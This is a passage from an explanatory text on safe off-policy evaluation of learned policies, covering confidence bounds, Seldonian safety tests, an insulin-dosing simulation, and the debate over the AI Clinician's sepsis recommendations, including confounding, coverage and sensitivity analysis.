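A *bootstrap bound* uses the records to gauge how much the estimate might vary. A computer draws 1,000 sessions at random from the 1,000 in the records, allowing repeats, and recalculates the estimate. It does this thousands of times. The bound is the value that only 5% of the results fall below, which here is about 0.58.

Both bounds are approximations that improve as records accumulate. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, wanted a bound that would hold for any number of records, however lopsided the weighted results. They started from the *empirical Bernstein bound*, which Maurer and Pontil had published in 2009:

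L = V_IS − √(2s² ln(2/δ) / n) − 7b ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1))

Here n is the number of sessions, δ is the acceptable chance of error (0.05) and b is the largest value a weighted result can take (8). The square-root term allows for the variation seen in the records. The last term allows for possible large values that haven't appeared yet, and it shrinks faster than the square-root term as n grows. For the tutor, L = 0.68 − 0.173 − 0.069 = 0.44.

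*Hoeffding's inequality*, an older bound, uses b but ignores s, and usually gives a lower figure.

| Bound | Valid for any number of records? | Result with 1,000 sessions | Sessions needed to exceed 0.61 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 0.575 | 2,200 |
| Bootstrap | No | 0.58 | 2,200 |
| Empirical Bernstein | Yes | 0.44 | 7,900 |
| Hoeffding | Yes | 0.37 | 19,600 |

The candidate fails all four tests. The last column assumes that the averages stay the same as more records arrive, which is optimistic. With 2,200 sessions, a candidate whose true pass rate is 0.68 would pass the normal test only about half the time, since its estimate is as likely to fall below 0.68 as above it. It would need about 5,100 sessions to have an 80% chance of passing.

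Small improvements take many sessions to prove. If the candidate were better by 0.035 instead of 0.07, the normal test would need four times as many sessions, whereas raising the confidence from 95% to 99% would only double the number. Steier (2025), in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, finds much the same pattern across the theory of the field, where the data required typically grows with the inverse square of the margin of error but only with the logarithm of 1/δ.

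The choice of estimator can also reverse the decision. Weighted importance sampling gives the same estimate with a standard error of 0.037, so its normal bound is 0.619 and the candidate passes. This would be a reasonable method to choose in advance, but a school that tries several methods and reports whichever one the candidate passes no longer has a 5% error rate.

### Harm that never appears in the records

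Hanna, Stone and Niekum (2016), in *Bootstrapping with Models*, call bootstrap bounds "semi-safe" because they are designed to have an error rate of about δ but don't guarantee that it stays below δ. But they report that bootstrapping can require only about a tenth as much data as guaranteed bounds, and they point out that medical researchers already rely on it for high-risk predictions.

That defense is fair when the outcome is common, but it fails for rare harms. For example, a risk limit might allow at most 2% of pupils to give up, and the records might show that none of 1,000 pupils did. The estimated harm is then zero, with no variation, so the normal upper bound is also zero. The bootstrap bound is zero too, because no bootstrap sample contains a pupil who gave up. The empirical Bernstein bound is 6.9%, because its last term remains even when there is no variation.

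By the rule of three, if none of the 100 pupils who saw a worked example gave up, the true rate among such pupils could still be as high as 3%. The candidate policy would show worked examples to 80% of pupils, so even if hints never made anyone give up, its overall rate could be 0.8 × 3% = 2.4%. These 1,000 sessions therefore can't show that the candidate meets a 2% limit, even though no pupil gave up in any of them.

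### Long sessions

The empirical Bernstein bound becomes useless when a session contains many decisions, because b, the largest possible weighted result, can be enormous. Thomas and colleagues showed this with mountain car, a standard test problem in which a car with a weak engine has to rock back and forth to get up a hill. They used 100,000 recorded attempts of up to 20 steps each. The true value had to lie between 0 and 1, and the estimate was 0.191. The largest weighted result in the data was about 316, but b was about 2.5 billion, so the empirical Bernstein method gave a lower bound of −129,703 and Hoeffding's gave one below −5 million.

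Their solution was to cap every weighted result at a threshold, which in this problem worked best at around 100. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on the true one. They chose the threshold using a twentieth of the records and calculated the bound from the rest, which gave 0.154. (An evaluator can't cap a harm in this way, because that would make the policy look safer than it is. The remedy is to put a lower bound on the share of people who are *not* harmed.)

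Even this improved bound needs a lot of data. In a simulation of online advertising based on a large company's website records, the old policy earned 0.0765 clicks per visitor and the new one 0.086. The bound needed data from two million visitors to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better. That was practical for a site with hundreds of thousands of visitors a day. The fractions game Refraction recorded 11,300 players in six weeks, and at that rate reaching two million would take about 20 years.

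Newer methods avoid multiplying weights. *Accountable Off-Policy Evaluation With Kernel Bellman Statistics* (Feng, Ren and colleagues, 2020) considers every function Q(s, a) consistent with the recorded rewards and changes of situation, within a margin for chance. The lower bound is the lowest value that any of these functions gives the candidate. *CoinDICE* (Dai, Nachum and colleagues, 2020) reweights the records slightly, in every way that chance could plausibly explain, and reports the lowest and highest values that result. Neither method needs the old policy's probabilities, an advantage for a school whose records come from teachers.

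Both groups report narrow intervals on simulated benchmarks, but their methods replace one assumption with another. Feng and colleagues assume that the true Q belongs to the family of functions they search, and Dai and colleagues need a set of features rich enough to represent it. A school can check the probabilities that its tutor saved, but it has no comparable way to check whether a family of functions contains the true Q, which depends on how children learn.

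### Choosing and testing on separate records

When a developer picks the candidate with the highest estimate, a lower bound calculated from the same records tends to be too high, like the estimate itself. The 2019 *Science* paper by Thomas and colleagues describes a procedure that avoids this:

1. The user states the harm to be limited and chooses δ.
2. The algorithm divides the records into a selection set and a test set.
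3. Using only the selection set, it looks for a policy that promises a high reward and also seems likely to pass the coming test.
4. It runs the *safety test*, which uses only the test set to calculate a confidence bound on that policy's harm.
5. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the policy. Otherwise it returns "No Solution Found", and the old policy stays in place.

The test set is not used to choose the candidate, so only one policy is tested and the usual statistics apply. The drawback is that the test has less data. If the school keeps 600 of its 1,000 sessions for the test and the averages are the same, the normal bound falls from 0.575 to 0.545.

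A school might be willing to risk a small loss for the chance of a gain. In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh let the user choose the lowest acceptable performance as well as δ. Consider a milder candidate that gives worked examples 30% of the time instead of 80%. Its estimated pass rate is only 0.63, but its largest weight is 3 instead of 8, and its normal bound from all 1,000 sessions is 0.591. If the school accepts anything above 0.59, the milder candidate passes and the bolder one fails. If the school insists on 0.61, choosing the milder candidate doesn't help. It would need about 3,800 sessions, because moving closer to the old policy shrinks the gain faster than the noise.

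### The insulin demonstration

People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals. Too little leaves their blood sugar high, while too much can cause confusion, coma or death. A simple formula sets the dose:

dose = (blood sugar − target) / CF + carbohydrates in the meal / CR

Someone has to tune CF and CR for each person. Thomas and colleagues tested whether an algorithm could do this safely for one simulated adult, using software that the US Food and Drug Administration accepts in place of animal trials. They assumed that a doctor had proposed a range for each setting. Every day, the simulation used a random pair of settings from those ranges, and the simulated patient ate three meals of random size at random times. Some settings within the doctor's ranges often caused dangerously low blood sugar.

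The algorithm could keep the doctor's ranges or choose one of 27 narrower options, each covering a quarter of the original area. The reward penalized any departure from the target and penalized low readings twice as heavily as high ones. A standard algorithm picked the option with the highest estimated reward. The Seldonian algorithm first rejected every option it couldn't show to be at least as safe as the doctor's ranges with respect to low blood sugar, then picked the remaining option with the highest estimated reward.

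Because there were only 27 options, the researchers tested them all on the same data instead of splitting the records. To compensate, they made each test stricter by dividing the permitted 5% error by 28 (the 27 options plus the doctor's ranges). The guarantee was approximate because they used Student's t-test, which is close to the normal bound.

The standard algorithm often made low blood sugar more common. The Seldonian algorithm never did in 200 trials, so by the rule of three its failure rate is below about 1.5%. It found an improvement sometimes with one month of records, often with about 75 days, and always with five months. The standard algorithm also needed around 75 days of records before its choices were safe at least 95% of the time, so the safety test caused little delay. The test mattered most in the early weeks, when the standard algorithm was choosing on too little evidence.

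The researchers repeated the experiment with ten simulated adults, and failures stayed well below 5%. This is good evidence that the procedure works when its assumptions hold, but the simulation guaranteed that they would. The patient's body didn't change over the year, and the settings varied at random from day to day. Without that variation, the records would have contained no information about alternative settings. Both algorithms also slightly increased the time the first patient spent with high blood sugar, a harm that the safety test didn't cover.

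### Staying close to the old policy

Developers run a safety test on a candidate policy after they finish training it. They can also train the candidate to depart from the old policy only where there are plenty of records.

Suppose a tutor has given 400 weak readers a hint and only four a worked example. Of those given a hint, 240 passed (60%), and of those given a worked example, three passed (75%). A program that relies on averages would switch every weak reader to worked examples because of results from just four children.

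In 2019, Laroche, Trichelair and des Combes proposed a remedy called *safe policy improvement with baseline bootstrapping*. The developer sets a minimum number of records, such as 50. If an action has fewer records than that in some situation, the new policy must give it the same probability as the old policy did. The remaining probability goes to whichever action looks best among those with enough records. Weak readers would therefore still see worked examples about 1% of the time, while other pupils, with more varied records, could get a new policy. The method guarantees that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the new policy's expected reward falls short of the old one's by no more than a stated margin. A higher minimum makes that margin smaller but leaves less room for improvement.

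*Pessimistic* methods instead lower the estimated value of each action, with larger reductions for actions that have less evidence. With a penalty of 1/√n, the hint's 60% falls to 55% and the worked example's 75% falls to 25%, so the program keeps giving hints. Steier's survey describes conditions under which pessimistic methods come close to the best policy, given enough data. The amount needed depends on coverage, and may be impractically large when the best policy relies on actions that are rare in the records. When coverage is poor, Steier advises collecting more data before launching.

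Wanjari (2026), in *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment*, applied a pessimistic method to hospital records of sepsis, penalizing treatment decisions according to their distance from the ten most similar decisions in the records. In the last steps of each patient's treatment, the resulting policy agreed with clinicians 86% of the time, compared with 75% for the same method without the penalty. It was also slightly better than the clinicians by its own value estimates. Neither result shows that patients would do better under the policy. Agreement with clinicians doesn't measure improvement, since a policy that always agreed with them would change nothing. The value estimates come from the same training as the policy, so if that training went wrong, the estimates could be wrong too.

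Both approaches guard only against a drop in the reward. A tutor trained with either could raise the pass rate on the next question while more pupils gave up. It makes sense to use these methods to propose a candidate policy, and to approve it only if it passes a safety test that measures the harm directly.

### Repeated tests

The 5% error rate applies to one run of the procedure. Thomas and colleagues note that after k runs, the chance that it has returned at least one policy that breaks the limit can be as high as kδ. If a company retrains its tutor every month and tests each version at δ = 0.05, the test guarantees only that this chance is at most 60% after a year. The actual risk may be much lower, since it depends on how many of the new versions are harmful.

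Reusing the test set makes an unsafe policy more likely to pass. A developer who gets "No Solution Found", adjusts the candidate and tries again on the same records is using the test set to choose the candidate. After enough attempts, some candidate will pass because it fits the quirks of those pupils.

A company can test each version on fresh records and divide δ by the number of tests planned, as with separate limits for several groups. With 20 tests, the tutor's normal test needs about 6,500 sessions instead of 2,200. A company that doesn't know how many versions it will release can give the first test half of δ, the next a quarter, and so on, so the total never exceeds δ. Either way, frequent updates require more evidence for each version, which is a reason to update less often.

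### Different pupils

Suppose that one pupil in five is still learning English. After a hint, 60% of both groups pass. After a worked example, 54% of the English learners pass, compared with 74% of the others. These figures match the tutor's overall results, but the candidate affects the two groups very differently:

| | Old policy | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils learning English (20%) | 59.4% | 55.2% |
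| Other pupils (80%) | 61.4% | 71.2% |
| All pupils | 61% | 68% |

With enough records, a safety test on the average would approve the candidate, and it would be right about the average.

The procedure allows a separate limit for each group. Thomas and colleagues tried this on the records of 43,303 Brazilian students, predicting their university grades from entrance exams. Three standard methods predicted grades that were too high for men and too low for women, and the two errors differed by about 0.27 points on a four-point scale. The researchers set a limit of 0.05 on this difference, and their algorithms met it with only slightly less accurate predictions overall.

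Few schools have that many records. Even if English learners benefited as much as the average pupil, the normal test would need about 2,200 sessions from that group, or 11,000 in all, to show it. The insulin algorithm could give a guarantee for a single person because a patient produces a new record every day and the harm shows up within hours, whereas a child's reading develops too slowly for such a guarantee.

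The same table shows that the approved candidate can become worse than the old policy if the population changes after launch. It is worse on average at a school where more than 70% of pupils are learning English. The safety test's result was still correct, because its guarantee covered only pupils like those in the records.

Wang, Gao and Zha (2020), in *Reliable Off-policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculate the worst result over a set of conditions that differ from the records by up to a chosen amount. Their example of such a difference is a vaccine tested on young, healthy people and later offered to the elderly. The amount is hard to choose. If it is too small, the worst-case result won't cover the next school, and if it is too large, no candidate policy will pass. A developer who knows how the new school differs can more simply recalculate the estimate for that mix of pupils,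 provided the records contain enough of each kind.

### A test that never approves anything

An algorithm that always returns "No Solution Found" never approves a harmful policy, so it satisfies every risk limit. Thomas and colleagues acknowledge this and say designers should also judge an algorithm by how often it finds an improvement.

Returning no policy can be the correct result. When the researchers changed the insulin limit to cover high blood sugar instead of low, the algorithm returned "No Solution Found" in all 32 trials. They checked the 27 options and found that every one either broke the new limit or lowered the reward.

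The refusal to approve the tutor's candidate policy means much less. If the candidate's true pass rate is 0.68, the normal test on 1,000 sessions would approve it only about 29% of the time, and the empirical Bernstein test less than 1%. A school that runs the Bernstein test on these records learns almost nothing, because it would almost always get the same answer for a good candidate as for a bad one. Evaluators should calculate this chance of approval before running a test and report it with the result.

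Refusing a new policy is safe only if the old one is acceptable. If the old policy is doing harm, every refusal prolongs that harm, so the school has a reason to accept a higher δ or a lower floor.

More varied records also reduce the number of sessions needed. If the old tutor had given worked examples 30% of the time instead of 10%, its pass rate would have been 0.63, reducing the candidate's lead. But the largest weight would have been 2.7 instead of 8, so the normal test would have needed about 1,150 sessions instead of 2,200.

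## When old records give the wrong answer

The safety test guards against chance errors in the records, but not against systematic errors, which remain however many records there are. These arise when doctors or teachers base their choices on something nobody wrote down, or when the records contain no examples of what the candidate policy would do. Hospital records often have both faults.

### A useful drug that looks deadly

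Suppose a hospital has records of 1,000 patients with an infection. Half were severely ill and half mildly ill, but the records don't include severity. Doctors could see how ill each patient was at the bedside, and they gave a drug to 80% of the severely ill and 20% of the mildly ill. The drug cut the death rate from 50% to 40% in severe cases and from 10% to 5% in mild ones.

| | Given the drug | Died | Not given the drug | Died |
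|---|---|---|---|---|
| Severely ill | 400 | 160 (40%) | 100 | 50 (50%) |
| Mildly ill | 100 | 5 (5%) | 400 | 40 (10%) |
| What the records show | 500 | 165 (33%) | 500 | 90 (18%) |

The evaluator sees only the bottom row, where patients who got the drug died nearly twice as often. They died more often because most of them were already severely ill when they got it.

As far as the records show, every patient had a 50% chance of getting the drug. If the candidate policy is never to give it, each untreated patient has an importance weight of 1/0.5 = 2, and the estimated death rate is 2 × 90/1,000 = 18%.

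| Policy | Deaths estimated from the records | True deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Current care | 25.5% | 25.5% |
| Never give the drug | 18% | 30% |
| Always give the drug | 33% | 22.5% |

The evaluation ranks the worst of the three policies first and the best one last. The worst policy would still pass a safety test, because the 95% upper bound on the death rate without the drug is about 21%, well below the current 25.5%. With a million patients, the bound would be close to 18% and still wrong.

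This is *hidden confounding*, where past decisions depended on an unrecorded factor that affects the outcome. If the records had included severity, the untreated patients would have had weights of 5 (severe) and 1.25 (mild), giving the correct estimate of (50 × 5 + 40 × 1.25)/1,000 = 30%.

*Challenges for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare* (2021) describes an experiment in which Oberst and Sontag simulated sepsis patients, so they could check how well a treatment policy really worked. They hid each patient's glucose level and diabetes status from the program that learned the policy. The policy looked good when they evaluated it from the records, but it performed poorly when they ran it in the simulator.

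A computer tutor that chooses between a hint and a worked example using only information it saves doesn't have this problem, because nothing outside the records influences its choice. It does have the problem if teachers can override it or pupils can ask for the help they prefer. Choosing at random, as in the fractions game Refraction, also avoids the problem.

### Actions missing from the records

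Now suppose the hospital does record severity, but doctors give the drug to every severely ill patient and treat mild cases as before. The records then contain no severely ill patients who went without the drug.

Importance sampling gives no warning of this gap. To estimate the death rate if no one were treated, it uses the 400 untreated patients, who were all mildly ill and of whom 40 died. The estimate is 5% (40 × 1.25/1,000), or 10% with weighted importance sampling, but the true rate is 30%.

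This is a failure of *coverage*, the extent to which the records contain the actions the candidate would take in the situations where it would take them. Unlike hidden confounding, poor coverage can be detected in the records. The importance weights should add up to roughly the number of patients, and here they add up to only 500. The evaluator can also count how many patients of each kind received each treatment.

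Such counts can still be too reassuring when treatment involves many decisions. If doctors have an even chance of giving the recommended dose at each of 13 decisions, only one patient in 8,192 will have received it every time.

### The AI Clinician

Doctors treat sepsis partly with intravenous fluids and vasopressors, drugs that narrow blood vessels to raise blood pressure. The right amount of each for a given patient is uncertain, and practice varies widely.

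Komorowski, Celi and colleagues (2018), in *The Artificial Intelligence Clinician learns optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*, tried to learn better doses from the records of 17,083 intensive-care admissions at one American teaching hospital. They summarized 48 measurements for each patient over four-hour periods, for up to three days, and sorted the results into 750 patient states. In each state, their program, the AI Clinician, could choose any of 25 combinations of five fluid levels and five vasopressor levels. It gained 100 points if the patient survived and lost 100 if the patient died.

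The researchers built 500 versions of the AI Clinician using 80% of the admissions. They used the rest to pick the version with the highest lower confidence bound, then tested it on 79,073 admissions at 128 other hospitals. Using weighted importance sampling, they estimated a median value of 84.5 for the AI Clinician and 56.9 for the doctors. The AI Clinician recommended less fluid than doctors gave and would have had patients on vasopressors 30% of the time instead of 17%. Deaths were also lowest among patients whose doctors happened to give doses close to the recommended ones.

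The design was careful in ways many studies are not. It used separate data for choosing and testing, and it reported a bound instead of only an estimate. But the size of the gain should have raised doubts. On a scale from −100 to 100, a difference of 27.6 points means about 14 fewer deaths per 100 patients. Only 16.4% of patients in the test hospitals died there, so the AI Clinician would have had to prevent most of those deaths.

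### What the critics found

*Evaluating Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Observational Health Settings* (Gottesman, Johansson and colleagues, 2018), co-written by three of the AI Clinician's developers, had given a warning a few months earlier. The researchers trained a separate sepsis policy on records from the same database, also with 750 states and 25 actions. Of 3,855 test patients, on average only 25 had received the recommended treatment at every step, so only those 25 counted towards the estimate of the policy's performance. Their stays were also unusually short, averaging 3.7 four-hour periods compared with 13 for all patients. Even a policy that always chose the doctors' most common action matched the treatment of only 167 patients at every step.

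Those counts show what similar data and methods can produce, though they don't apply to the AI Clinician itself. With one estimator, the policy that looked best was never to give fluids or vasopressors. Most patients who had received neither were at low risk, as in the example where every severely ill patient got the drug. The learned policies also tended to recommend minimal treatment for the sickest patients. Doctors had treated nearly all such patients aggressively and many had died, so the program ended up recommending an approach that doctors had hardly ever tried.

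Gottesman and colleagues also undermined the argument from matching doses. In their data, too, deaths were lowest when actual doses were close to the recommended ones, but the same pattern appeared when they replaced the recommendations with random doses or no treatment. Sicker patients get larger doses and die more often, so any policy that usually recommends small doses will tend to match the doses survivors received.

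The recommendations also depended on the random starting point used to sort patients into 100 states. When the researchers repeated the sorting from different starting points, the resulting policies agreed with the original on only about 26% of treatment choices.

Jeter, Josef and colleagues (2019) criticized the AI Clinician in *Does the “Artificial Intelligence Clinician” learn optimal treatment strategies for sepsis*. They pointed out that in the developers' own results, giving no drugs scored higher than the doctors' treatment in most of the 500 versions. They also rebuilt the system and found that it recommended no treatment for one patient during long periods when the patient's blood pressure was below the usual target.

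Komorowski, Celi and colleagues replied in *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Clinician and optimal treatment strategies for sepsis* (2019), objecting that the rebuilt system was a different model. It used one-hour periods and only 5,366 patients, all of whom had received both fluids and vasopressors. They also said that one patient proves little, and that the patient's own doctors had tolerated the low blood pressure for more than ten hours, probably for reasons not recorded in the data.

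On coverage, they pointed out that they had excluded doses doctors rarely gave. In 513 of the 750 states, more than 5% of patients had received the recommended treatment. They agreed that the estimate for giving no drugs rested on the healthiest patients, but said this did not affect the AI Clinician, which recommended more vasopressors than doctors gave.

The reply is convincing about the rebuilt system, which is weak evidence of how the original would treat patients. The reply is much weaker on coverage. A treatment that 5% of patients receive at a single decision gives almost no coverage over 13 decisions, and an evaluation of a policy that uses more vasopressors can still depend on a few unrepresentative patients. The remark about the doctors' hidden reasons also supports the critics, because an evaluation can't adjust for reasons missing from the data.

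Both sides agreed that the AI Clinician was not ready for patients. Komorowski and colleagues called it a proof of concept that needed testing in real time.

### Four hazards and a bedside study

Members of the team later worked with clinicians to define four hazardous decisions, then counted how often doctors and the AI Clinician made them (Festor, Jia and colleagues, 2022, *Assuring the safety of AI-based clinical decision support systems*). This check doesn't require estimating what would have happened to patients under different treatment.

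| Situation | Hazardous decision | How often doctors made it in that situation |
|---|---|---|
| Low blood pressure | No vasopressor and little or no fluid | 53.7% |
| High blood pressure | Maximum vasopressor | 2.5% |
| Low blood pressure and a sign of too little fluid | No fluid | 53.8% |
| Normal blood pressure and signs of too much fluid | Maximum fluid | 37.4% |

The AI Clinician made fewer hazardous decisions than doctors in three of the situations and did not differ significantly from them in the third one listed. The researchers then retrained it with a 30-point penalty for each hazardous decision. Over 984,269 decision points, doctors had made 21,489 hazardous decisions, while the original program recommended 20,079 and the retrained one 18,929.

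The retrained program therefore still recommended 88% as many hazardous decisions as doctors had made. The researchers meant to limit the program's possible actions, but they penalized hazardous decisions instead of banning them. A ban would have cut the number to zero, but it would also have blocked some decisions that doctors make deliberately. Doctors may keep blood pressure high after certain brain hemorrhages, or leave it low in a dying patient. The figure of 53.7% therefore partly reflects reasons missing from the records.

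The same study shows why estimated values need a check against common sense. Its estimates were 99.5 for the original program, 90 for the retrained one and 0 for doctors. If the scale was still −100 to 100, these values mean that almost nobody would have died under the original program and half of all patients would have died under the doctors. But in the hospital where the data came from, about 19% of the original study's patients died within 90 days.

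The next step was to test the program with current patients. According to MedPath's *AI Clinician XP2*, a copy of a trial registry entry, off-duty doctors in a study called XP1 saw batches of patient data and the program's advice, so the advice could not affect care. XP2 was then to run the program at the bedside in four London intensive-care units, with a planned enrollment of 64. The plan was to record technical failures, whether doctors agreed with each dose, and whether they would change their prescription. The researchers designed XP2 to prepare for a large randomized trial, so even a successful result would not show that the program saves lives.

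Another copy of the entry, *AI Clinician XP2* (2023), lists the study's status as unknown. XP2 was due to finish in June 2023, but nobody had updated the entry since February of that year. If either study has published results, they are hard to find.

### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

No statistical test can prove that the records include every relevant cause. *Sensitivity analysis* estimates how strong an unrecorded cause would have to be to overturn the result.

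In the example with 1,000 patients, the records put the odds of getting the drug at 1 to 1 for everyone. Suppose something unrecorded could multiply or divide a patient's odds by up to Γ. An untreated patient's true weight could then be anything from 1 + 1/Γ to 1 + Γ, instead of exactly 2. The worst case gives the largest weight to the 90 who died, so the death rate under the policy of never treating could be as high as

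90 × (1 + Γ) / 1,000

With Γ = 1 there is no hidden cause, and the estimated death rate if no one is treated is the original 18%. At about Γ = 1.8, the top of the possible range reaches 25.5%, so never treating no longer looks better than current care. Severity made the odds of treatment 4 to 1 for severe patients and 1 to 4 for mild ones, so the right value is Γ = 4. The possible death rate then runs from 11% to 45%, which includes the true 30%.

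An evaluator who doesn't know the right value can report the threshold of 1.8 and ask whether an unrecorded cause could plausibly be that strong. The strength of the recorded causes is one guide. If low blood pressure triples the odds of treatment, it would be rash to assume that no unrecorded cause could nearly double them.

A popular shortcut is the *E-value*, which VanderWeele and Ding introduced in 2017. For a risk ratio RR, it is

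E = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

Patients given the drug died 33/18 = 1.83 times as often, which gives E = 3.07. An unrecorded cause linked equally strongly to treatment and to death could explain away the drug's apparent harm only if both links were risk ratios of at least 3.07. Severe illness is strong enough to explain it, because it is four times as common among treated patients and raises the risk of death at least fivefold.

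Sensitivity analysis becomes less useful as decisions accumulate. If a hidden cause could throw off each weight by a factor of 1.2, the product of 13 weights could be wrong by a factor of nearly 11. The range of possible results may then be so wide that it excludes nothing. The evaluator can narrow the range by assuming the hidden cause affects only one decision, such as the first dose on admission, but then has to defend that assumption.

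### The stroke study

An evaluation can also go wrong even when the relevant causes are on record. In *Confounding Masquerading as Improvement*, Rhee (2026), a researcher at the company JLK, studied drugs that help prevent another stroke, using a Korean registry of 129,033 patients. The main analysis covered 44,894 of them, and Rhee trained policies to choose among six drug combinations. The reward was based mainly on disability three months later, scored from 0 (no symptoms) to 6 (dead).

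The learned policy scored 0.0069 better than the doctors in fitted Q evaluation, a difference that was just statistically significant. Adding a penalty for patients who worsened soon after the stroke raised the gain to 0.0101 and lowered the p-value to 0.0002. The E-value was about 18, so an unrecorded cause would have had to be extraordinarily strong to explain the result. Even so, the gain was only about 6% of one point on the disability scale.

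Rhee then trained a model to predict each patient's disability from what was known before treatment. The new reward was predicted disability minus actual disability, so a patient counted as a success only if she did better than predicted. A patient's prognosis on arrival doesn't depend on which drugs she gets later, so adjusting for it should shift the value of both policies equally and leave the gain unchanged. If the gain changes a lot, the evaluation probably counted differences in prognosis as effects of the policy.

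The gain of 0.0069 fell to 0.0033, and the gain of 0.0101 fell to 0.0025 once Rhee had also adjusted the penalty. Neither remaining gain was statistically distinguishable from zero. The E-value had not revealed this problem because it concerns unrecorded causes, and the problem came from the reward.

The comparison is imperfect because the original reward included extra terms for death and excellent recovery, which the adjusted one left out, and because Rhee trained a new policy for each reward. The one-year disability results avoid the first problem, and there the gain fell from 0.0133 to −0.0004. The adjustment may also remove some real benefit. Rhee puts this at no more than 27%, which would make the three-month gain 0.0045, still less than 3% of a point.

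From this experience Rhee drew up a checklist with six steps.

| Check | Result in the stroke study |
|---|---|
| 1. Confirm the gain with fitted Q evaluation | The learning program's own estimates were 5 to 131 times higher |
| 2. Require an effective sample size of at least 10% of the records | 0.21%, too small for importance sampling |
| 3. Calculate an E-value | About 18, a pass |
| 4. Remove patients' prognosis from the reward | The gain was no longer distinguishable from zero |
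| 5. Compare with simpler causal methods | One showed a gain that shrank by 75–90% after the same adjustment; another found no significant drop in repeat strokes |
| 6. See whether results for subgroups hold up | A pattern across hospitals vanished; a difference by severity of stroke remained |

Three well-known medical papers, including the one on the AI Clinician, don't report steps 1, 4, 5 or 6. Missing step 1 matters less than it may seem, because fitted Q evaluation has its own weakness. It works only if the model can represent the true values. Step 2 takes little work and would have exposed the problem with the 25 sepsis patients immediately. Rhee derived the checklist from a single registry and acknowledges it still needs validation elsewhere.

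### Checking whether the weights balance the patients

Good importance weights make the treated and untreated groups comparable. In the first example, if the records include severity, the 400 severely ill patients who got the drug each have a weight of 1.25 and the 100 mildly ill ones each have a weight of 5. Each of these two sets then counts as 500 patients, so the weighted group is half severe and half mild, like the hospital as a whole. Statisticians call this *covariate balance* and often check for it in medical studies.

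Spear, Pope and Sebire (2026), in *Evaluating covariate balance for long time horizon Markov decision processes*, found that research on learned sepsis treatment had not checked covariate balance, so they checked it themselves. They used the standard sepsis data and the same 25 treatments as the AI Clinician, with up to 18 four-hour periods per patient. In the test data, weighting improved the balance only for the first two periods, or eight hours. After that, the balance was worse with weighting than without it. When the treatments were limited to the five fluid levels, the improvement lasted four periods.

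Two common ways of limiting the effect of large weights, capping them and dividing by their sum (as weighted importance sampling does), misleadingly made weighting appear to help throughout. Once every weight has reached the cap, all the weights are equal, so the weighted comparison is the same as the unweighted one.

Spear and colleagues conclude that either these studies are at high risk of bias or the check doesn't work over so many decisions, and that either way nobody can call the studies statistically robust. That seems right for treatment that lasts days.

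They overstate the check by calling it a test for hidden confounding. Passing it shows only that the recorded characteristics are balanced, though failing it does show that something is wrong. If the 1,000 records had included age, and doctors had ignored it when giving the drug, the ages would have balanced perfectly, but the treated patients would still have been four times as likely to be severely ill.

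### Policies that stay close to common practice

Evaluation can fail when a policy strays too far from the records, so developers can design policies that stay close to them. In *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning*, Matsson, Rao and colleagues (2026) used a decision tree to group patients whom doctors treat alike, then built policies from the most common treatments in each group. Allowing more of the common treatments keeps a policy closer to current practice and makes it easier to evaluate. In data on rheumatoid arthritis and sepsis, some of these policies had better estimated results than current practice.

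A rough calculation shows how much this can help. Suppose doctors choose the most common treatment 50% of the time and one of the two most common 80% of the time. Over 13 decisions, a policy that always picks the most common treatment matches 0.5¹³ of patients, or fewer than one patient out of 3,855. A policy that uses both treatments in the same proportions as doctors do matches 0.8¹³, or about 212 of the 3,855.

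Such a policy can't discover a good treatment that doctors rarely use. Gottesman and colleagues consider this reasonable and would aim for a tool that helps doctors "mimic the best doctors at their best moments".

Restricting the choices improves coverage but doesn't reduce hidden confounding. In the first example, half the patients got the drug and half didn't, so both options were common, but the evaluation still ranked them in the wrong order.

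### What clinicians can add

Clinicians reviewing a policy can catch absurd advice that scores well in a statistical evaluation. Any intensive-care doctor would reject a policy of never treating sepsis, however high its estimated value. Review is less reliable when the right choice is less obvious, because doctors may favor advice that resembles their own habits and reject improvements that depart from them.

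*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) compared estimates from records with expert judgment for another sepsis program. Weighted importance sampling on 6,928 patients put the program 2.97 points ahead of doctors overall, but 2.98 points behind among patients with abnormal results in several organ systems. That shortfall could have been due to chance, but the program did significantly worse for these patients than for others.

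The researchers then had five sepsis experts rate every possible treatment for a set of complex cases and gave six of the cases to 228 physicians. By the experts' ratings, physicians working without the program chose an optimal treatment 47.1% of the time. If they had always followed its recommendation, the figure would have been 31.8%. The ratings therefore confirmed the problem seen in the subgroups, which was not visible in the favorable average.

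Physicians who saw the recommendation chose an optimal treatment 56.3% of the time, often by improving on poor advice. This was far better than always following the recommendation, but not significantly better than working without it. Evaluating the program's policy alone could not have predicted how physicians would use its advice.

Evaluators can also add *counterfactual annotations* to the records themselves. These are experts' estimates of what would have happened under a treatment the patient didn't get, and they can fill gaps in coverage. In the example where every severely ill patient got the drug, suppose doctors estimate that half would have died without it. The estimated death rate for never treating then rises from 5% to the correct 30%.

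The accuracy of the estimate depends on the doctors' guess. If they had said 30% instead of half, the estimate would have been 20%, and never treating would have looked better than current care. Annotators who work only from the records also can't see what the records omit, so they can't correct for hidden confounding. Experts also disagree with each other. In the study by Sivaraman and colleagues, physicians working without the program chose, between them, an average of 7.7 different treatments for each case.

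### Whether old records can justify a trial

Rhee argues that good results from old records should count only as hypotheses until they pass checks like those in the stroke study. Gottesman and colleagues are somewhat more hopeful. They think ignoring data that could improve care would be unethical, and that current methods are well suited to suggesting small changes to existing policies.

The disagreement is smaller than it sounds, because a trial requires only a reasonable prospect of benefit and a tolerable risk, not proof that the new policy is better. How strong the evidence from the records must be depends on what the policy would do to patients. Weak evidence may be enough if the policy chooses between two fluid doses that doctors already use for similar patients. But if the policy would withhold treatment from the severely ill, no estimate from confounded records could justify a trial,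 because no reasonable minority of experts would choose to withhold it.

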